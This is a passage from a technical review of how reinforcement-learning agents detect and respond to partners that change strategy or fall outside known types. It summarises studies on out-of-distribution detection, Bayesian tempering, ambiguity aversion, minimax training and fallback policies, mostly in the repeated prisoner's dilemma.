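*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) contains the clearest test with partners from outside a library of known strategies. In a soccer game and a pursuit game, the opponent began with a strategy from the library and switched at episode 200 to one outside it. In the soccer game, BPR+ and a newer program, Bayes-ToMoP, quickly detected the change and eventually learned the best response. A program that always chose its prediction from the known strategies failed, as did one with a fixed number of specialist networks. These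 agents had many episodes to notice the change and recover, whereas a meta-learned agent has to do so within a single game.

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) presents a faster method that tracks a running error to detect policy switches during play. But the method assumes that the opponent switches among a fixed set of policies, so it addresses the return of a familiar type.

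### Detectors for deep reinforcement learning

A robot or game-playing network can also meet conditions that were absent from its training. Noticing this is called out-of-distribution detection. One approach measures how uncertain the agent is about the value (expected future reward) of its actions. Another trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm when the prediction fails.

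Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) tested the first approach in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates, and raised an alarm when it was more than one standard deviation above the training average. They then moved the start and goal in a maze, or the landing pad in a rocket-landing game. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found, reached 0.958 in the maze and 0.903 in the landing game. Its accuracy improved as the layout differed more from the training layout. A version that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network was unreliable.

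In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) compared a new detector based on predicted transitions with four earlier detectors. One of the four, by Sedlmeier and colleagues, measures value uncertainty instead. Only its single-network version was tested, so an ensemble might do better than these results suggest.

The table compares that version with the new detector by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

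| Environment | Rarely visited states: value uncertainty | Rarely visited states: predicted transitions | Altered physics: value uncertainty | Altered physics: predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.737 |

Value uncertainty did about as well as predicted transitions in three of the four environments when the agent reached a state it had rarely visited. It did worse in all four when familiar states began to lead to unexpected results. A partner that changes its rule mid-game can cause the second problem, because mutual defection is familiar and only the partner's reply to it is new.

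Prashant and colleagues set their threshold using only transitions from the training environment, which lets them control how often familiar transitions raise an alarm. They describe the threshold as guaranteeing a certain rate of correct detections, but training data can't establish how often unfamiliar transitions will raise an alarm.

A larger comparison also supports using predicted transitions. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments with faulty sensors and actuators. Their own detector, which scores transitions with a forward and a backward prediction model, had an average AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.864 for disagreement within an ensemble of predictors. The backward model added nothing useful, and they recommend the simpler forward version.

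Much of the gain came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised the AUC by 0.040 at a medium fault level. Averaging also delays detection, and 20 steps is a long time when a partner gives up after five rounds. With its threshold set to catch 95 percent of faulty steps, the main detector also flagged about 13 percent of normal ones.

The same study found that eight of the 15 detectors falsely detected a change in runs where nothing had changed. Their scores drifted during an episode, so late steps looked abnormal compared with early ones. The researchers removed this effect by comparing each step with the same step of an unaltered run. Tests with changing partners would need a similar control, because an agent's forecasts normally become sharper as it learns about its partner.

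The agents in these deep-learning studies acted alone, and the researchers changed layouts, physics, sensors or actuators, never partners. In principle, a detector could treat the partner's reply as the next state, and the predictive learner of Weis and colleagues already forecasts such replies. But a pool of partners has many sets of normal transitions, rather than the one set of a single environment, so the predictor has to adapt during the game. As it adapts to a new kind of partner, its errors may shrink before the detector flags that partner.

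*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier test of eight detectors on LunarLander, includes a fault that alters the lander's motion only when the agent fires its main engine. This is the nearest equivalent to a partner that changes only its response to cooperation. It was the hardest of the nine faults to detect, even though the lander could still fire that engine, and the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.636. An agent that always defects would never see how its partner responds to cooperation, so such a detector would have no relevant transitions to score.

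## How to act when no known type fits

An agent that has rejected every type on its list still has to act in the next round. It can put less confidence in its beliefs, so that a wrong one does less harm and is corrected sooner, or it can ignore them and follow a fall-back policy. Some of these remedies help an agent that defects on reformed cooperators, some help one that trusts novel defectors, and some reduce one error but make the other worse.

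### Giving all evidence less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen studied a repair for Bayes' rule, often called tempering, that first raises each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\eta(\theta\mid H)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,L(H\mid\theta)^{\eta}$$

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and with a rate of 0 the agent never learns anything.

After 50 rounds with the partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time, a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the odds for the friendly type from 3.5 billion:1 to 9:1. The agent is no longer certain, but its forecast of cooperation falls only from 0.90 to 0.82.

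Tempering does almost nothing to help the agent with a partner that defects for 50 rounds and then always cooperates. It shrinks the evidence from both halves of the game equally, so the agent still needs 50 cooperations to return to even odds. Tempering also hardly helps with the partner that played tit-for-tat for 50 rounds and then always defected. A learning rate of 0.1 makes the agent stop cooperating two rounds sooner and finish with 3 points instead of 1.

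A tempered agent is also slower to give up on a partner. The agent that considered only the defector and the mirror, which usually copies its last move, gave up after two defections in reply to cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.1, it may tolerate as many as 18. It would still give up by about round 20, so it would not notice a partner that reforms at round 31.

This caution slows learning when the list is right. An agent facing a friendly partner needs about 26 rounds on average, instead of three, to become 99 percent sure the partner is friendly.

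The best learning rate depends on the partner's actual behaviour, so Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, a method that chooses the rate from the data. For each candidate rate, SafeBayes goes through the observations in order and calculates how badly, on average, a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next one. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss. In their curve-fitting experiment, SafeBayes picked a rate of about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary updating.

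SafeBayes would not help with the 60 percent partner. The friendly type's average loss on this partner's moves is 0.98 and the unfriendly type's is 1.42, so total loss is lowest when the posterior settles on the friendly type as fast as possible, and SafeBayes would tend to choose a learning rate of 1. It chooses a much lower rate only when the ordinary posterior stays spread over hypotheses that predict differently, but a confidently mistaken agent's posterior is concentrated on one type.

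### Expecting the partner to change

An agent recovers faster if it gives old evidence less weight than new. It could, for example, multiply its log odds by 0.9 before adding each new move. After 50 defections, seven cooperations would then bring it back to even odds. With a factor of 0.8, four would be enough, just in time for a partner that gives up after five rounds.

A more principled method is to build change into the prior. Suppose the agent believes that in each round there is a 2 percent chance that the partner switches from one type to the other. If *p* is its probability for the friendly type after the last move, its probability before the next move is

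$$p' = 0.98\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$$

and it then applies Bayes' rule as usual. The odds against the friendly type now never rise above about 390 to one, however long the partner defects, and two cooperations are enough to make the friendly type the likelier one. The table compares the agents' forecasts of cooperation in the next round, for a partner that has defected 50 times and then begun to cooperate.

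| Cooperations since the change | Bayes' rule | Learning rate of 0.1 | Old log odds times 0.9 | 2 percent chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The same prior helps an agent that has stopped cooperating and can no longer learn anything. Under Bayes' rule with a fixed partner, the probability that the partner is a mirror stays at 1.2 percent for the rest of the game. If the agent allows that the partner may have changed, that probability rises to 10 percent after five rounds and 18 percent after ten. With 60 rounds left, a 10 percent chance is more than enough to justify trying cooperation again.

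After a long run of mutual cooperation, the traitor's first defection lowers the mirror's probability from 99.7 to 83 percent. The second lowers it to 33 percent and the third to 5 percent, so the agent stops cooperating after a few betrayals rather than after 49.

Expecting change is therefore the only one of these adjustments that helps a great deal with both errors, but it has drawbacks. An unfriendly partner that never changes will cooperate twice in a row nearly once per hundred-round game, and each time the agent will briefly treat it as reformed. The agent also loses a point whenever it tests a permanent defector. A cleverer defector could cooperate once in response to a test, giving up at most a point, and then earn 2 points per round until the agent stops trusting it again.

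Networks can learn to account for change. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks to predict sequences whose source changed at hidden points. The networks closely approximated known Bayes-optimal algorithms and behaved as if they were inferring when the source had changed and what it had changed to. A comparable pool of partners for the agents of Weis and colleagues could give each partner two random memory-one policies and a random round at which to switch between them.

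Such a pool would contain the partner that always defects for 30 rounds and then plays tit-for-tat, but not one whose change depends on the agent's conduct over many rounds, such as the partner in the opening example. An agent trained on random switches learns that partners change regardless of what it does, so it has no reason to try to prevent a change. The uniform draw would also still favour defection, so an agent that correctly noticed a change would usually be right to keep defecting.

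### Acting on ambiguity

The adjustments so far change how an agent updates one set of beliefs. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) proposed that an agent should keep several sets of beliefs and act differently when they disagree. Their proposal relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known, as with dice, and ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent treats both alike, because it assigns a single probability to every outcome.

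Their agent has an ambiguity set Δ, which holds several rival priors over models of the world. A cautious agent values each action *a* by the prior under which it does worst:

$$Q(a)=\min_{p_\omega\in\Delta}\;\sum_{\theta}p_\omega(\theta)\sum_{o}p_\theta(o\mid a)\,r(o)$$

Here θ is a model, *o* an outcome and *r*(*o*) its reward. Suppose 70 rounds remain and the partner either copies the agent's previous move or always defects. Steady cooperation earns the agent 68 points from the copier and −70 from the defector, while steady defection earns it nothing from either. One prior gives the copier a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4. Steady cooperation therefore has an expected value of about 54 points under the first prior and −15 under the second. An agent that averaged the two priors would expect about 20 points from cooperation and prefer it to defection. The cautious agent uses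 the lower value, −15, and prefers to defect.

The agent could instead switch to a default policy once the ambiguity set becomes large enough, regardless of what the models in the set predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention an agent that stops acting.

An ambiguity set over a fixed list of types does not prevent confident misidentification. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that the priors become more alike as evidence accumulates and eventually converge on the best available model. If, with the 60 percent partner, one prior starts at 9 to 1 against the friendly type and another at 9 to 1 in favour, the odds for that type after 50 rounds are about 390 million to one and 31 billion to one. Both priors then lead to near certainty that the partner is the friendly type, which is wrong.

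In their experiments, the ambiguity set is an ensemble of neural networks, which can disagree for a different reason. Training has three stages:

1. Several agents with different random starting weights train separately on familiar tasks, until they all perform about equally well.
2. The researchers freeze these agents and train a top-level policy, which receives the ensemble's estimates of each action's value instead of the situation itself. It trains on the familiar tasks and on some that the ensemble has never met.
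3. They test the whole system on tasks that are new to both.

The ensemble's members agree on familiar tasks because training pushed them all towards the same answer. They tend to differ on other tasks, where training had no such effect. The top-level policy can learn what usually follows when the members disagree.

In the main test, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles. Red marbles were worth −1, white 0 and green +1. The ensemble trained only on these colours, while the top-level policy also trained with blue marbles, whose value the researchers set in advance. At test time the second urn contained yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the policy. The ensemble's estimates varied more as the number of yellow marbles rose. Agents trained with blue worth −1 avoided the urn with yellow marbles, and those trained with blue worth a positive amount preferred it. The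 pattern was similar when agents had to discover the urns' contents by drawing marbles over 20 steps, and when they moved around a grid collecting marbles, some of which were an unfamiliar grey.

With no information about what yellow marbles were worth, the agents treated them as they had learned to treat blue ones. If this method were applied to partners, the unfamiliar partners in the second stage would determine how the agent treated all later strangers. An agent that met mostly hostile ones would learn to defect on reformed cooperators, while one that met mostly well-meaning ones would learn to trust novel defectors.

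The networks in the ensemble would also have to disagree at the right moment. Separately trained networks might well disagree about a partner that has defected 30 times and then cooperated four times, because such a partner is rare in the memory-one pool. They would probably agree about a partner that reforms but waits for the agent to cooperate first, since their inputs would show only more mutual defection. There seems to be no published test of the ensemble method in a social dilemma.

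### Worst-case training with partners

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) tested worst-case reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, although without an ensemble. Usually an agent trains with a fixed mixture of partners. In this method, an adversary keeps adjusting the mixture to make the agent do as badly as possible, and the agent adapts to the changes.

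The adversary can aim to minimise the agent's score or to maximise the agent's regret, which is the gap between that score and the best score anyone could get with the same partner. These aims differ when a partner always defects, because the agent's score will be low whatever it does, but its regret can be zero.

Villin and colleagues used a three-round game in which players scored 4 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. They trained agents with nine simple partners, including tit-for-tat, always-defect and random play, then tested the agents with 512 random policies similar to those nine.

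| What training optimised | Average score | Score in the worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Average score over equally likely partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

The agent that optimised its worst-case score mostly defected. The adversary had kept pairing it with a partner that always defected, so it had no practice with cooperative partners, and Villin and colleagues observe that it had not learned how to respond when one cooperated. Its largest regret, 9 points, equals the difference between three rounds of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection. It still had the highest average score in the test. Three rounds leave little time to gain from cooperation, and defecting as often in a longer game would lose more points.

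Cautious, worst-case training did better in a cooking game where both players earn the same reward for every soup they deliver. Agents trained this way averaged 196 with held-out partners and scored 66 with the worst one, compared with 151 and 34 for agents trained on equally likely partners. Preparing for a bad partner in this game means learning to get more done with it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it means learning to defect.

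Villin and colleagues also prove that these worst-case guarantees extend to new partners that are close enough to a training partner. If the partners' move probabilities differ by less than ε in every situation, summed over the possible moves, the agent's score changes by less than

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T^{2}\,\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$$

where *T* is the number of rounds and ‖ρ‖<sub>∞</sub> the largest payoff in a round. Their test policies had an ε of 0.5, so the bound allows a change of 11.25 points in a game where scores run from 0 to 15. In a hundred-round game with payoffs of at most 2, a guarantee of 10 points would need an ε of 0.001. A partner that changes from always-defect to tit-for-tat is nowhere near that close to either.

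### Defecting, copying or testing

Many cautious agents would fall back on defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because it guarantees at least zero points against any partner. But always defecting treats a partner that has reformed and now cooperates just as badly as mistaking it for a defector would.

An agent can meet the worst-case criterion without defecting permanently. Suppose the agent has been defecting along with its partner, and from now on copies the partner's previous move. It cooperates only after a round in which the partner cooperated, and that round earned it at least 1 point. It can lose at most 1 point by cooperating, so its total never falls below zero, the same guarantee permanent defection gives.

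The next table compares fallbacks that begin in round 31, after 30 rounds of mutual defection. The last column applies only if the agent can leave the game for 0.2 points a round.

| Partner's behaviour from round 31 | Always defect | Copy the partner | Cooperate twice, then copy | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 140 | 71 | 70 | 14 |
| Cooperates for five rounds, then gives up if the agent has not joined in | 10 | 71 | 70 | 14 |
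| Copies the agent's previous move | 0 | 0 | 68 | 14 |
| Cooperates once, then always defects | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −2 | 14 |

Copying solves the opening example without recognising the partner. It also limits the damage if the partner starts defecting, because the agent loses one point and then stops cooperating. However, the agent gives up the chance to exploit a partner that cooperates whatever the agent does.

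Copying fails when the partner also copies, since each repeats the other's defection. To escape, the agent has to cooperate twice in a row. If it cooperated only once and then copied, the two would take turns defecting, and the agent would earn 35 points over the 70 rounds instead of 68.

This test risks 2 points. If the partner must be either the copier or always-defect, an agent that weighs probabilities should run the test when it gives the copier a probability above about 3 percent. An ambiguity-averse agent would run it too, unless one of its priors put the copier below that. So the cautious agent in the example with priors of 0.9 and 0.4 rejects unconditional cooperation but would accept a test.

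An agent that tests its partner only after detecting a mismatch would never test one that waits for the agent to cooperate first. The agent could test on a schedule instead. If it cooperates for the first two rounds of every 20 and otherwise copies its partner's previous move, it loses 10 points over 100 rounds to a permanent defector. If the partner defects for 30 rounds and then copies the agent, the partner first cooperates in round 42 and the agent finishes with 54 points, compared with none for an agent that always defects.

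### Leaving the game

If leaving earns 0.2 points a round, an agent that maximises its worst-case score will leave every partner it does not recognise, because leaving at round 31 guarantees 14 points and staying guarantees none. This protects it completely from novel defectors but ends the game with every reformed cooperator.

Testing the partner briefly is often better than leaving at once. If the partner is the copier, the agent earns 68 points by cooperating twice and continuing. If the partner is a permanent defector, the agent loses 2 points and then collects 13.6 from the outside option, for a total of 11.6, which is 2.4 less than it would get by leaving at once. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the partner is the copier is above about 4 percent.

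In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), the value of leaving a partner depends on who else is available. Twenty agents learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either player could end the partnership after any round. Each was then paired at random with another available agent it knew nothing about. Agents based their choices only on their partner's last move and how long the two had played together.

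When agents could stay with a partner or leave, mutual cooperation rose to about 75 percent of outcomes, whereas agents rematched at random every round soon learned to defect. Most agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner and then stay. After that, they generally cooperated, either always or as long as the partner did, and many left a partner that defected. Because agents nearly always defect against new partners, leaving a good partner means losing at least another round of cooperation, which makes the threat of leaving credible.

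An agent needs to stay after a partner's first defection because almost every future cooperator in this population opens by defecting. The agents do not stay with defectors for long, however. When Russell and colleagues also let them learn a separate policy for the second round, the agents mostly defected for two rounds before cooperating, and mutual cooperation fell to about 60 percent. If a partner needed 30 rounds to start cooperating, the agents would usually leave long before then. The agents also learned alongside the partners they met, so the study does not test how they would treat a stranger from another population.

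An agent can learn more about a partner by watching it play with others. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues let agents choose whom to play with. When agents knew only how others had treated them directly, mutual cooperation stayed below 20 percent, except when both players learned from each choice of partner, which raised it to a little above 40 percent. When one random bystander also saw each game, mutual cooperation exceeded 90 percent in a population of 30. Such observations could especially help an agent that always defects, because they might show how a partner responds when someone else cooperates.

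### Partners from an unknown population

No fall-back works with every partner. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) begins with a game in which the agent has two options and faces one of two partners. One partner rewards the first option with 2 points a round, and the other rewards the second. If the agent ever picks the wrong option, its partner switches permanently to a safe move worth 1 point a round. The agent must make its first choice without knowing which partner it faces, so the best it can guarantee is an average of 1.5 points a round, by choosing at random.

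Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out permanent grudges. They consider only partners with which any fixed option, if the agent sticks to it for ever, earns the same long-run average whatever happened before. Even then, in an endless game, every learning algorithm has some partner with which it earns less than the best fixed option would. Their proof uses a game where the players score a point if they pick the same one of *N* options, and it deals separately with two ways of learning:

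- If the agent eventually settles on one option, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on it matches the agent only on an option that the agent was unlikely to choose.
- If the agent never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long each trial will last and starts to match the agent only after that. The agent nearly always moves on just before its patience would have been rewarded.

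For algorithms that may do either, the shortfall can be at least about ½((*N* − 2)/*N*)² points a round, or 0.32 out of a possible 1 with ten options. Each of these partners is built to defeat one particular algorithm, and some could not run on any computer. But ordinary learners can cause a milder version of the problem. A partner using fictitious play, a standard learning rule, responds to how often the agent has chosen each option so far. If the agent has chosen the first option 30 times, the partner will not follow it to the second until the agent has chosen the second 31 times. An agent that tries the second option for only ten rounds will wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

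Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that an agent could assume its partner's behaviour makes sense given some plausible belief about the agent. This assumption would exclude partners designed only to frustrate the agent, but Loftin and Oliehoek leave designing algorithms that use it to later work.

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) ask whether it helps to know that the partner comes from a population whose members cooperate well with one another. They also assume that each member does nearly as well as it would have done by repeating the best single action against the same partner moves.

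Even this is not enough, because members may recognise one another by a private convention. They might open with a sequence of moves that works as a handshake, and switch to a safe policy with anyone who gets it wrong. An outsider has to learn the handshake from recordings of members playing each other. Over *T* rounds, with *N* possible moves, a handshake of *k* rounds and *K* recorded games, the partner's expected shortfall is at least of the order of

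$$(T-k)\,\min\left\{\frac12,\;\frac{N^{k-2}-1}{2K+1}\right\}$$

With three possible moves and a 12-round handshake, this bound does not begin to fall until there are about 59,000 recorded games.

Their solution, called imitate-then-commit, has the agent imitate members of the population only for a short opening period, while recording how often each pair of moves occurs. The agent then picks one of the partner's moves at random, weighted by how often the partner made it. For the rest of the game, it plays its own moves in the proportions in which they occurred alongside that move. A partner that adapts sensibly will do at least about as well against this as it did in the opening.

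The agent therefore needs enough data to imitate only the opening. The part of the error that comes from imperfect imitation is at most

$$\frac{N^{2(\hat T+1)}\,\hat T\,\log K}{K}$$

where *T̂* is the length of the opening. With two possible moves and a five-round opening, a million recorded games bring this down to about 0.28, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. To imitate all of a hundred-round game, the same bound would require more than 10<sup>60</sup> games.

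These results offer little help in the prisoner's dilemma. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure success against the equilibria of a single round, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two members that always defect count as cooperating well. Their requirement that members do nearly as well as their best fixed action also rules out steady cooperation, because defecting would have earned 1 point more in each round. For the same reason, the safe policy that their example members use with outsiders would drift towards defection in this game. Imitation requires recordings of the partner's own population, which an agent facing an entirely new kind of partner does not have.
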